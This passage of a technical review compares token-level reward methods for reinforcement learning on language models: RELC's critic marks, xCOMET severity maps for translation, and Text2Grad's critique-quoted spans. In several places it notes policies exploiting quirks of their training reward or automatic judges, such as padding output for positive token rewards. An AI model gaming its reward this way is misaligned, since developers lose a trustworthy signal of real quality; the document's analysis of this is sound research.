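| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Worst toxicity in 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| Summary preference score | 2.34 | 3.25 | 3.87 |
| Summary ROUGE-L | 26.97 | 22.11 | 19.51 |

The model before RL is plain GPT-2 Large in the first four rows and a version fine-tuned on human-written summaries in the last two. ROUGE-L measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order.

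The improvement on negative prompts is large, and worse English doesn't fully explain it. RELC's continuations were slightly more predictable to another language model than PPO's, which is a rough sign of fluency. But they were less varied, scoring 0.76 on the paper's measure of distinct word pairs, compared with 0.80 for PPO and 0.85 for the original model. In the toxicity test, RELC and PPO were equally diverse.

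Cao and colleagues took the PPO figures for sentiment and toxicity from a 2022 paper by another group, so some of the difference may come from training settings unrelated to the critic. The same paper introduced a stronger method, QUARK, which reached 46.55% on the negative prompts and 3.5% in the toxicity test, but RELC beat that too. Cao and colleagues' learning curves with and without the critic are better evidence for its effect than the comparison with borrowed scores. The policy with the critic learned faster in all three tasks.

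The choice of scorer matters just as much. The sentiment test used a new classifier and a new type of text, so the policy couldn't do well merely by exploiting quirks of its training reward. That was possible in the toxicity test, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, and in the summary test, because the preference score comes from the reward model used in training.

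A higher preference score therefore shows that RELC was better at raising the reward on new posts, not that people would prefer its summaries. ROUGE-L fell by about 7.5 points from the fine-tuned model to RELC, more than it did under PPO. Cao and colleagues point out that ROUGE measures quality unreliably and that preference scores agree better with human annotators. That's a fair defence of a summary that uses different words from the reference. But a policy that had learned to raise its reward at the expense of summary quality could also produce a higher preference score and a lower ROUGE-L.

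A smaller experiment trained GPT-2 Medium with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference, as the sequence-level reward. Adding the critic did not significantly speed up learning on ROUGE-1, even though the critic was prompted to find segments unlikely to match the reference. It did speed up learning as measured by the preference model, which was not the training reward in this run.

So the critic's marks seem to reflect a standard for summaries that is closer to the preference model's than to ROUGE. This is evidence that the critic judges summaries well, but weaker evidence that it improves credit assignment. If it had only helped locate the causes of a low ROUGE score, the policy's ROUGE score should have risen.

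### A model that criticises its own output

GPT-3.5 contains much more knowledge than GPT-2 Large, and the gains might come from its marks transferring some of that knowledge to the smaller model. To test a case without a stronger critic, Cao and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 as both policy and critic. They trained the policy with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

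| Toxicity test with Llama 2 | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average worst toxicity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 17.6% | 0.320 | 0.70 |
| With an added instruction, no RL | 7.0% | 0.238 | 0.52 |
| PPO | 10.2% | 0.250 | 0.71 |
| RELC, Llama 2 as critic | 3.9% | 0.176 | 0.72 |

This is probably the paper's most useful comparison, because the PPO result can't come from the 2022 paper, which predates Llama 2, and no stronger model marks the text. The critic still cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by more than half. The learning curves also showed faster learning for sentiment, where Llama 2 again marked its own text.

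One plausible explanation is that a model can recognise a toxic phrase in a finished text more easily than it can reliably avoid one while writing. The original Llama 2 could evidently tell which phrases were toxic, but continuing a web page didn't require it to use that ability. The row with an added instruction fits this explanation, because the instruction alone worked better than PPO, although it made the text much less varied. RELC may have trained the policy to do by default what the model could already do when asked.

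Perspective supplied the sequence-level reward in this experiment as well, so the policy wasn't learning from its own judgement alone.

### Does the location of the marks matter?

RELC differs from ordinary PPO in at least three ways. The critic adds a second evaluation of the whole output, since outputs with more bad phrases get lower total rewards. Its rewards also arrive before the final score, and they are assigned to particular words. Any of these differences could speed up learning, but only the last is credit assignment.

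A control with randomly placed rewards can test whether the policy benefits from the critic's quotations or only from its overall opinion of the sentence, provided the total reward stays the same. In the film sentence above, the critic gave two rewards of +0.2 and three of −0.2, for a total of −0.2. The program could shuffle those five numbers among the eight words, so that "brilliant" might get −0.2 and "but" +0.2. This would preserve the total, and with it the critic's overall opinion. If the policy learned just as quickly from the shuffled rewards, the critic would be useful as an extra scorer, but its quotations would add nothing.

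A looser control would also choose the number and signs of the rewards at random. The total reward would then no longer depend on the quality of the sentence, so the control would remove the critic's overall assessment as well as the error locations. Any critic with some accuracy could easily beat this control, and that result would not show whether the policy needed information about which words were at fault.

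This worry is reasonable, because the uniform control by Chan and colleagues came close to attention-based placement in dialogue. But the texts in the sentiment task here are short, which makes early rewards less valuable. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first of 20 tokens still receives about 38% of a reward given at the last one. Having rewards nearby is therefore a less likely explanation for RELC's gain on sentiment, and the critic's second opinion remains a likely one.

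Cao and colleagues also trained a sentiment policy on the critic's rewards alone, without the classifier's score. They plotted its classifier score during training but gave no results for it on the test prompts. This run tests how well the marks work as a complete objective, which is harder than supplementing another reward. When the marks are the only reward, a continuation with 20 words of praise earns ten times as much as one with a single two-word compliment, which encourages the policy to pile up praise. A classifier's score for the whole text doesn't grow in proportion to the number of compliments, so including it helps counter this incentive.

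### Counting the cost of the critic

Cao and colleagues claim better sample efficiency, and their learning curves support this in the narrow sense that the policy reached a given reward with fewer sampled outputs. But each output took more time, and training took 2.3 times as long on average with GPT-3.5 as the critic and twice as long when Llama 2 acted as its own critic.

By these ratios, ordinary PPO could take 2,300 steps in the time RELC takes for 1,000. RELC therefore saves time only if it reaches the desired reward in fewer than 43% of PPO's steps, or fewer than half with Llama 2 as the critic. If PPO has stopped improving below that reward, extra steps won't help it, and RELC is worth the extra time anyway. Cao and colleagues report a higher final reward for RELC on sentiment, though they trained for only one pass through the data.

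Time is also a poor measure of computation here. GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the delay depended on rate limits and response times, which Cao and colleagues note made the extra time hard to measure precisely. A reply can be slow because it waited in a queue, or fast because it ran on a lot of hardware.

The paper reports that its method learned faster in the ROUGE experiment with "equivalent training samples and computational resources". The total computation can't be equal if the critic's is included. The researchers evaluated the policies every 100 training steps, and at the same number of steps, the run with a critic has done all the computation of the other run plus the critic's. The two runs are equal in samples and perhaps in the computation used for the policy.

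A full count would include the tokens the critic reads as well as those it generates. The sentiment prompt contains a few hundred words of instructions and examples to mark a continuation of at most 20 tokens. A program can store the processed form of the fixed part and reuse it, which avoids most of the computation spent on reading, but for summaries it would still have to process a new Reddit post each time. At one call per output, a single pass over the 30,000 training posts requires 30,000 calls to a model much larger than the policy. The critic's share of the total computation can be much smaller when the policy is large and its outputs are long, so the ratio of 2.3 doesn't carry over to other systems.

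### What later work kept and changed

The weighted sum has lasted, although *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* moves it from the reward to GRPO's advantage.

*SCAR* (2025), which cites RELC, also aims to find out which words mattered, but without a critic. It divides the existing reward using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. A phrase's share is the average change in the score when that phrase is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the phrases could be added. The shares add up to the full text's score minus the score of an empty text, so nobody has to choose a weight like 0.2 or worry that a critic has introduced a different standard. However, the reward model must score many incomplete versions of each text, and SCAR can't reveal faults that the reward model misses in the full version.

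*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) raises a more basic objection to rewards of plus or minus one. It argues that turning mixed verbal feedback into numbers can be unclear or arbitrary. For example, RELC's summary prompt asks the critic to label each flaw, with labels such as "Factually Incorrect" or "Irrelevant", but the reward formula doesn't use the labels. A rambling ten-word clause can therefore lower the policy's reward more than a two-word false date.

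## Translation errors scored by severity

RELC gave every bad word the same penalty. Machine translation researchers could vary the penalty by severity because they already had a scale for grading errors. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework (MQM), professional translators highlight each error in a translation and grade it as minor, major or critical. Several groups have trained automatic error detectors on these annotations. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used one such detector, xCOMET, as the critic and turned its grades into token rewards.

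### What xCOMET learned and what it returns

In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained multilingual model in three phases. The model first learned to predict the 0-to-100 scores people had given to about a million whole translations. It then learned to label individual tokens, using 194,000 translations with error labels. The last phase used about 25,000 of the best annotations and focused again on whole-text scores. Critical errors make up only about 1% of the errors in the largest set of annotations, so Guerreiro and colleagues added nearly 18,000 translations that were unrelated to the source or stuck in repetition, and labelled them all critical.

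The finished model takes a translation together with its source, a human reference translation or both. It returns a score for the whole text and labels each token as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Adjacent error tokens then form one span, which gets the most severe label among them.

xCOMET often disagrees with human annotators about where the errors are. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of marked text that is really wrong with the share of real errors that the model marks. The 3.5-billion-parameter version, which Ramos and colleagues used, scored 0.27 out of 1 with a reference translation and 0.24 without one. GPT-4 scored 0.26 in the same test. Newer detectors still find this hard. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.31 for two evaluators based on language models, which found only about a fifth of the annotated errors. Its test data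 and matching rules differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with xCOMET's.

Blatant errors are easier to detect. When Guerreiro and colleagues planted errors such as wrong numbers or added negations, the smaller xCOMET model marked at least one error in about 98% of the Chinese–English translations and 90% of the Hebrew–English ones. But when it marked several spans in one sentence, it gave them different severity grades only about 35% of the time. A reward scheme with four grades will therefore often use only two in a given sentence, one for correct text and one for errors.

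### Matching characters to tokens

xCOMET and the policy split text into tokens differently, so the training program can't simply copy labels from one set of tokens to the other. Ramos and colleagues use character positions instead. The program splits the finished translation with the policy's tokenizer and records where each token starts and ends. Any token that overlaps a marked span, even by one character, gets that span's grade.

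If a token overlaps several spans, it gets the worst of their grades. For example, if "abc" is a single token with a minor error on "a", a major one on "b" and a critical one on "c", the whole token counts as critical. Ramos and colleagues say this follows MQM practice, where the most severe problem in a region determines its quality. The rule also avoids length-weighted averages, which would vary with how the tokenizer split the text.

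The drawback is that severe grades spread to minor errors. xCOMET gives each span the worst grade among the neighbouring tokens it joins, so a trivial error next to a critical one has already become critical before the matching starts.

Within a span, not every token deserves the penalty. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, give the example of a translation that says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". If the tokenizer splits the wrong word into "dis" and "guise", only "dis" is a bad choice, because "guise" is the natural way to continue. Their method fine-tunes a model directly on translations that people have marked, without RL, and uses this loss for each error span:

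$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w|\,\log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

Here $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the token probabilities in the span, and $|w|$ is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. Making "dis" unlikely is enough to make the product small, so training doesn't have to lower the probability of "guise". Ramos and colleagues give both tokens the same reward and rely on PPO's value model to identify which token determined the word choice.

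### One translation through the severity map

A severity map assigns a reward to each grade. Take the French sentence "La réunion commence à huit heures mardi", which means that the meeting starts at eight on Tuesday. The policy translates it as:

> The reunion starts at nine on Tuesday

Suppose xCOMET marks characters 5 to 11, "reunion", as a minor error and characters 23 to 26, "nine", as a major one. The policy's tokenizer splits "reunion" into two tokens, and both overlap the first span. The table gives the rewards under the standard MQM weights, under the map that Ramos and colleagues propose, and under a version of their map with negative numbers.

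| Token | Grade | Standard | Proposed | Negative version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | correct | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| re | minor | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| union | minor | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| starts | correct | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| at | correct | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| nine | major | −5 | 2 | −4 |
| on | correct | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Tuesday | correct | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Total | | −7 | 50 | −13 |

A translation of the same length with no errors would score 0 under the standard map, 64 under the proposed one and −8 under the negative version, so the two errors lower the score by 7, 14 and 5 points respectively. Under the proposed map, 8 of the 14 points are for the minor error, because "reunion" is two tokens long. Under the standard map, the wrong hour lowers the score more than twice as much as the wrong noun.

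### Five maps and one improvement

Ramos and colleagues tried five maps on English-to-French translation. They fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on human translations and then trained it with PPO. COMET22, a neural network trained on human judgements of translations, scored the results.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
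| Fine-tuning only, no RL | | | | | 86.01 |
| Proposed | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Proposed, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only the proposed map beats fine-tuning. With three others, the score ends up within 0.15 points of fine-tuning, so the RL stage made almost no difference on this measure. The reversed standard map makes the score clearly worse. "Reversed" is a slightly misleading name, since all five maps reward correct text most and none rewards a worse error more than a milder one. Any of the five would have been a reasonable choice for a developer.

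Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to gradual steps between the rewards, and argue that abrupt changes destabilise training. That could explain why the reversed standard map, which drops from 25 to 5, failed. But it doesn't explain why the reversed version of their own map failed, because that version uses the same four numbers with a minus sign and is just as gradual.

Those two maps differ in sign and in where the largest step falls. The proposed map takes off 4 points for a minor error, another 2 for a major one and another 1 for a critical one. The reversed map's steps are 1, 2 and 4. So the successful map mostly separates correct text from incorrect text, with smaller differences between severities. This may suit a critic that locates errors poorly and grades their severity even less reliably, but the experiment can't confirm it because sign, step size and overall scale all change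 at once. A useful further test would subtract 8 from every entry in the proposed map, giving 0, −4, −6 and −7, which would keep the steps the same but remove the reward for correct words.

The sign matters because positive token rewards favour longer output, and here no score for the whole text offsets this. Under the proposed map, adding two unmarked tokens to the faulty translation above would raise its total from 50 to 66, which is more than the 64 a perfect translation of the original length would receive.

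In translation, an all-positive map also has the advantage that the policy loses 8 points for leaving out a correct word. Under the standard map, an omission may go unpenalized because it leaves no span to mark. The positive map may therefore help the policy translate the whole sentence.

Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's clipping, which limits each update, helps reduce the bias towards length, but the incentive remains in the next round of updates. Their tables don't give output lengths, so the best evidence is indirect. It comes from BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Padding normally lowers BLEU, but the score rose from 45.63 after fine-tuning to 46.58 with the proposed map, so any lengthening was probably small. Translation also has a fairly natural stopping point, and the same map might lengthen outputs more in open-ended writing.

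The results in the table suggest that, at least for someone starting on a new task, choosing a map is harder than the paper's conclusion that developers can do it easily and with little overhead. However, the proposed map also improved COMET22 in German and on two other policies.

### Token rewards against sentence rewards

The main comparison uses English-to-German texts from WMT24, a 2024 translation competition. The policies are NLLB, Tower (a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised in translation) and Gemma 2 (a 9-billion-parameter general model). The numbers are COMET22 scores.

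| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| xCOMET's score for the sentence | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
| Sentence score computed from error marks | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| Token rewards from error marks | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 65.50 | 72.26 | 69.96 |
| Token-level BLEU | 65.49 | 72.22 | 70.02 |

Token rewards do better for all three models, most clearly for Tower. The third row is the most informative control because it uses the same critic's marks but averages them into one score. For Tower, using the marks token by token added 2.25 points. That gain can't be attributed to placement alone, because the two versions also have different objectives. Token rewards are summed, so their total grows with the number of tokens, unlike an average.

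In the BLEU rows, token-level BLEU, which gives partial credit as the translation grows, did no better than BLEU for the whole sentence. Giving rewards more often was evidently not enough by itself to improve results here, although token-level BLEU is a poor guide to which words are wrong.

The advantage of token rewards also seems to depend on PPO. Ramos and colleagues repeated the English-to-French experiment with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. In their version, each token's own reward directly scales its update, without a value model. With the positive map, even a critical error gets a push of +1, compared with +8 for a correct word. Token rewards beat the sentence score from the same marks by 0.17 points under REINFORCE and by 1.09 under PPO. One likely reason is that PPO subtracts the value model's forecast, which can make the push on an error negative. But PPO also limits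 each update and penalises drift from the starting model, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Ramos and colleagues also report more stable training. With token rewards, the average reward rose steadily, while with sentence rewards it fluctuated more. They caution that the two reward scales aren't comparable. A smoother reward curve still helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it is weak evidence of translation quality.

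The gains were larger on longer inputs, in this case short paragraphs. Most training sentences were shorter, so the result suggests that the policy generalised well beyond its usual training length. To test whether long inputs explained the whole gain, Ramos and colleagues trained a hybrid that used token rewards only for sources of above-average length and sentence rewards for the rest. Tower scored 73.20 with the hybrid, compared with 72.41 for sentence rewards and 74.66 for token rewards. The hybrid kept only about a third of the gain, which suggests that token rewards on short sentences matter too. The score may also be lower because mixing two reward scales in one run makes training harder.

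xCOMET is slow next to a word-counting metric. It processed 764 tokens per second, compared with 224,000 for BLEU, a ratio of nearly 300. At that rate, marking a 40-token translation takes about a twentieth of a second. But the extra cost applies mainly to a developer who is switching from BLEU. Both the sentence score and the marks come from the same network, so someone who already trains on xCOMET's score can have the marks for little more.

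### What human raters saw

The automatic scores need checking because COMET22 and xCOMET are both neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, and they may share blind spots. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and judges it. In one experiment, a program generated 20 English-to-Chinese translations of each text and used COMET22 to choose among them. The COMET22 score rose by 1.2 points compared with ordinary output, while BLEU fell by more than 4. Choosing with BLEURT, another neural metric, also distorted COMET22 scores, though less, so evaluating with a different neural metric doesn't solve the problem.

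Pombal and colleagues studied choosing outputs and filtering training data, not RL, and they expect the distortion to be weaker when a metric influences a model only through training. Human ratings from Ramos and colleagues help show how much of the improvement they report is real. For these ratings, two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations by NLLB from an older test set, WMT18, on a scale from 0 to 100.

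| | Fine-tuning | Sentence rewards | Token rewards | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translator 1 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Translator 2 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 60.0 |

Both kinds of RL beat fine-tuning, but neither is clearly better than the other. One translator rated them equal and the other slightly preferred sentence rewards, while token rewards scored 1.1 points higher on COMET22 on the same test set. Pombal and colleagues cite an estimate that, without interference, people prefer the better-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the gap exceeds one point. Neither translator preferred token rewards, which suggests that at least part of the COMET22 gain on WMT18 comes from the relationship between the two metrics.

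On WMT24, the raters did score Tower's translations higher with token rewards than with sentence rewards. Across 50 texts from each of four length ranges, the average with token rewards was 82.6, a gain of 2.3 points, and the gain was larger for longer texts. It is more credible because BLEU and the character-based metric chrF also rose, whereas such overlap measures fell in the experiments by Pombal and colleagues when neural metrics chose the output. The correlation between the two raters was moderate, at 0.59, so a difference of 2.3 points on 200 texts is encouraging but not conclusive. Text length may not be the only reason the results changed between the two tests, since Tower is also a different policy from NLLB.

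### The unexplained fall in chrF

Unlike the other results, chrF scores on IWSLT2017, the dataset used for French, got worse with token rewards. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. It fell from 67.59 after fine-tuning to 60.07 with token rewards for English to French, and from 67.69 to 61.17 for French to English.

Ramos and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between reward and metric. xCOMET rewards meaning, so the policy may produce a good translation that uses different words from the reference. In their German example, the source describes someone "splurging on a new set of frames". The policy trained on sentence rewards wrote that the person had bought new glasses. The policy trained on token rewards used a verb meaning to treat oneself, and translated "frames" correctly. The second translation's chrF score was 4 points lower,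 but its human rating was 92, compared with 76 for the first.

This clearly happens in individual sentences, but it doesn't fit the French results well. BLEU also depends on matching the reference's wording, yet it rose in both French directions. chrF fell to about 60 under all five severity maps. If the policy had started to paraphrase freely, the other scores should have moved too. But under the standard map, chrF dropped by 7 points while BLEU and the four neural metrics stayed within 0.1 points of their fine-tuning scores, which suggests that the translations had barely changed.

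In German, by contrast, chrF moved by less than 0.3 points in either direction on WMT18. The cause may therefore be something specific to the French runs, such as a formatting change that affects characters more than words, or a difference in how the researchers computed chrF.

To support their explanation, Ramos and colleagues took the WMT24 German translations where chrF fell and xCOMET rose most sharply, and found that human raters preferred the token-reward versions. But xCOMET predicts human ratings reasonably well, so a sample chosen for rising xCOMET scores was likely to favour the new policy. They had no human ratings for French, where the large fall occurred. Reading a few dozen French outputs side by side would probably settle the question.

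### Later work mostly scores the whole translation

Most newer RL systems for translation still give each output a single reward. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) gives a correctly formatted answer 1 point plus a quality score, which can come from word overlap, a neural metric or both. In *PEGRL* (2026), a model also edits each translation, and the translation's reward is the average reward of its edited versions.

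*Hy-MT2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, comes closest to Ramos and colleagues because its critic also lists errors by severity. A language model starts from 100 and takes off 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. A fatal error, such as writing in the wrong language, reduces the score to 0. The program then divides the result by 100 and subtracts a length penalty:

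$$P_{\text{len}} = \min\left(0.5 \times \frac{|L_{\text{ref}} - L_{\text{out}}|}{L_{\text{ref}}},\; 0.5\right)$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the reference and the policy's translation. A translation with one major error (15 points) and one minor error (3 points) gets a reward of 0.82. If it is also 20% longer than the reference, the reward falls to 0.72. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token, so the update depends on an error's severity but not its location. The length penalty, which the map by Ramos and colleagues lacks, discourages both truncated and padded translations.

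Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRRM* that the bigger problem is scoring each translation separately. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of outputs. A critic that reads them one at a time often gives several the same top score, even when some are better, and the advantages vanish. Their reward model reads the whole group, compares the candidates in writing and then ranks them. Existing models also ranked candidates better when they saw them together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 70% of the time, compared with 56% when it scored them separately.

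This objection also applies to error marks. If xCOMET marks no errors in two translations of equal length, both get 8 points on every token, although one may read much better. Such ties should become more common as the policy improves. A critic that compares outputs could break them, but the reward model by Yang and colleagues does not identify which words made the difference. A system could combine the two approaches, using a group ranking for the overall score and error marks for individual tokens.

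Neither approach removes the risk of training against an automatic judge. *Mending the Holes* (2026) is about policies that exploit flaws in reference-free metrics. Its reward adds two checks to the quality score, one on the output language and one on whether the translation's words correspond to words in the source. The second check can detect omitted content that a critic has no span to mark.

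## A written critique turned into marked passages

xCOMET learned from a grading scale that translators already used. Summaries, computer programs and answers to open questions have no such scale, though people comment on them in plain sentences all the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, train a critic that writes a short critique and then quotes the passages the critique is about. The training program turns those quotations into token rewards. The figures below come from the paper's January 2026 version, which Wang and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

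### From a comment to a reward

GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, does the first round of marking. It reads a prompt and an answer, reasons through the answer's strengths and weaknesses, writes a one-paragraph critique, and lists the answer's good and poor phrases. Each phrase must be an exact quotation that the critique supports. For summaries, GPT-4o may list at most two phrases of each kind.

In one of the paper's examples, the critique objects that a summary leaves out someone's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. GPT-4o lists "200 page unpublished novel" as good, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The whole summary might read:

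> First time author with a 200 page unpublished novel needs advice on finding a good editor.

Neither of the phrases listed as poor is necessarily false. The prompt also allows GPT-4o to list a phrase as poor if more important content could replace it, so a complaint about missing content can still lead to a penalty on words in the response.

Next, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model learns to write the same kind of critique and lists. This smaller model is the critic during RL. The program finds each quoted phrase by its character positions, as in the translation system by Ramos and colleagues, and gives +1 to every token in a good phrase, −1 to every token in a poor phrase and 0 to the rest. PPO then trains the policy. Counting each word as one token, with no discount and no value model, the novel summary gets:

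| Words | Reward per word | Return at the first of these words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First time author | −1 | −3 |
| with a | 0 | 0 |
| 200 page unpublished novel | +1 | 0 |
| needs advice on | 0 | −4 |
| finding a good editor | −1 | −4 |

The return is 0 at the start of the praised phrase and −3 at its last word, "novel", because each return includes the penalties that come later. Wang and colleagues define a "natural language gradient" that scales each token's update by its own mark, which would be +1 throughout the phrase. But their training program computes advantages from the marks with PPO's usual formula, so the value model has to learn to separate the praise from the penalties that follow.

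The policy never sees the critique. Only the quoted phrases affect the reward, though writing the explanation may lead the critic to choose better phrases. Other methods use written feedback more directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to produce the revision at the first attempt. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) has the model rewrite phrases that people disliked and trains it to prefer each new version to the one before.

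### Marks as the whole reward

Text2Grad keeps ordinary PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model but replaces the score on the last token with the critic's marks. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes the penalty.

RELC, by contrast, added its critic's marks, at a weight of 0.2, to a classifier's score for the whole text. That score could still be low if the critic missed a bad phrase. In Text2Grad, an answer with no marks earns 0 whether it is flawless or full of errors that the critic missed. Text2Grad doesn't require the developer to choose a weight between two rewards, but its reward depends much more on the critic's accuracy.

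As with RELC, longer quotations count for more, so the policy gets more reward as more of its text is praised. In the summary annotations, good phrases average 8.6 tokens and poor ones 6.9, so one of each gives a total of +1.7, while two good phrases and no poor ones give about +17. The limit of two phrases restricts this effect for summaries, but GPT-4o's prompt for open questions has no such limit.

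For code, the prompt gives GPT-4o the program's test results and any error output, and asks it to list code that causes failures and code that works but could be better. It doesn't ask for good passages, yet the paper reports the critic's accuracy on "positive" tokens in code. If the improvable code is labeled positive, the policy earns +1 for passages that GPT-4o said could be better. That would still teach the policy to prefer working code to broken code.

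### How well the critic matches GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues compared the critic's marks with GPT-4o's. Precision is the share of the critic's marked tokens that GPT-4o also marked, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the critic also marked. The last column shows human judgments of whether the quoted phrases were correct and whether the critique justified them.

| Dataset | Poor: precision | Poor: recall | Good: precision | Good: recall | Human agreement |
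| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries (SLF5K) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 86% |
| Open questions (UltraFeedback) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 82% |
| Code (KodCode) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 94% |

The critic does best on faulty code, where a bug is often in a definite place. On open questions, GPT-4o left unmarked or marked as good more than half of the tokens that the critic marks as poor, and the critic misses nearly four-fifths of those that GPT-4o marked as poor. A policy trained on the critic's marks still did better than one trained with ordinary PPO.

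Some of the disagreement probably isn't error. GPT-4o is instructed to pick only the most important phrases, so an answer with five weak sentences may have several equally good sets of marks. That would explain how three human annotators, who reviewed 100 examples per dataset, could accept 82% of the marks on open questions. But reviewing marks is easier than making them, and people can accept a plausible mark that they would never have made. We also can't learn much from their approval about the errors that the critic missed.

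An unreliable critic can still push the policy in the right direction on average. Suppose GPT-4o would mark 10 of every 100 tokens as poor. With a recall of 0.22, the critic marks 2.2 of those 10, and with a precision of 0.46, it also marks about 2.6 of the other 90. A token that GPT-4o considers poor therefore has a 22% chance of being penalised, compared with about 3% for any other token. Over many answers, this difference can outweigh the false marks if they are scattered. But if the critic keeps penalising the same harmless habit, training on more samples will only reinforce the policy's tendency to avoid it.

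In the paper's test on open questions, the critic quoted 736 phrases as good and 400 as poor, and its precision was higher on the good ones. The policy could therefore improve mainly by writing more of what the critic reliably marks as good, rather than by avoiding what it marks as poor.

As with RELC, the critic may also be better at judging a whole answer than at locating its faults. One could test this by adding up the marks and putting the sum on the last token, so the novel summary would get −3 at "editor", but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

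### Results against PPO

All policies in the main experiments are 8-billion-parameter Llama models. ROUGE-L again measures overlap with a human-written summary. The code figure is the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four sets of Python exercises. For open questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench rate answers, while ARC-Challenge tests science and common-sense reasoning.

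| Test | Before RL | PPO | Text2Grad, no reasoning in annotation | Text2Grad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| MT-Bench | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad beats PPO on every benchmark, but by varying amounts. On code, most of the gain comes from MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and MBPP+, its version with extra tests. The MBPP+ score rises from 55.8 to 61.6. On HumanEval+, another set with extra tests, the score rises only from 61.0 to 61.6, which is one more problem out of 164. The paper's text gives the HumanEval+ gain as 3.6 points, but that is the difference between the two averages.

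The results also hold on Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. Text2Grad averaged 45.3 on code, against 42.4 for PPO and 42.9 for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On AlpacaEval, Text2Grad scored 29.4, PPO 19.6 and DPO 26.2, so the large gain over PPO there is partly due to PPO's poor performance.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of token rewards, because the two reward models were trained on different data. For summaries and open questions, PPO's reward model was trained on preferences that came with the datasets, while Text2Grad's critic was trained on GPT-4o's critiques. If GPT-4o's judgements were better than those preferences, Text2Grad could outperform PPO even without better credit assignment. For code, Wang and colleagues built PPO's preferences by running programs against tests. It would have been useful to add a baseline that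 rewarded each new program directly by its test results, without a reward model.

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers, and GPT-4o supplied the critic's training data, so the judge and the critic may share preferences. This is less of a concern for ARC-Challenge, which has fixed answers. Text2Grad leads PPO by 1.7 points on that benchmark.

ROUGE-L doesn't depend on a judge, but it mostly measures whether a summary resembles the ones in the dataset. GPT-4o's own summaries score 0.203, well below PPO's. Still, its rise here is a good sign, since ROUGE-L fell when Cao and colleagues trained a policy to summarise with RELC. The critic's marks evidently moved the policy closer to what people had written, even though GPT-4o's prompt didn't include the human summary.

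### Convergence and cost

On summaries, Text2Grad reached its best reward after 75% of the training steps and PPO after 97%, which Wang and colleagues count as 22% faster convergence. However, each policy has its own reward, so comparing when the rewards peaked doesn't tell us how long the two policies took to write equally good summaries. PPO also peaked so close to the end that it may still have been improving. If so, more training would have raised its best reward but made it look slower.

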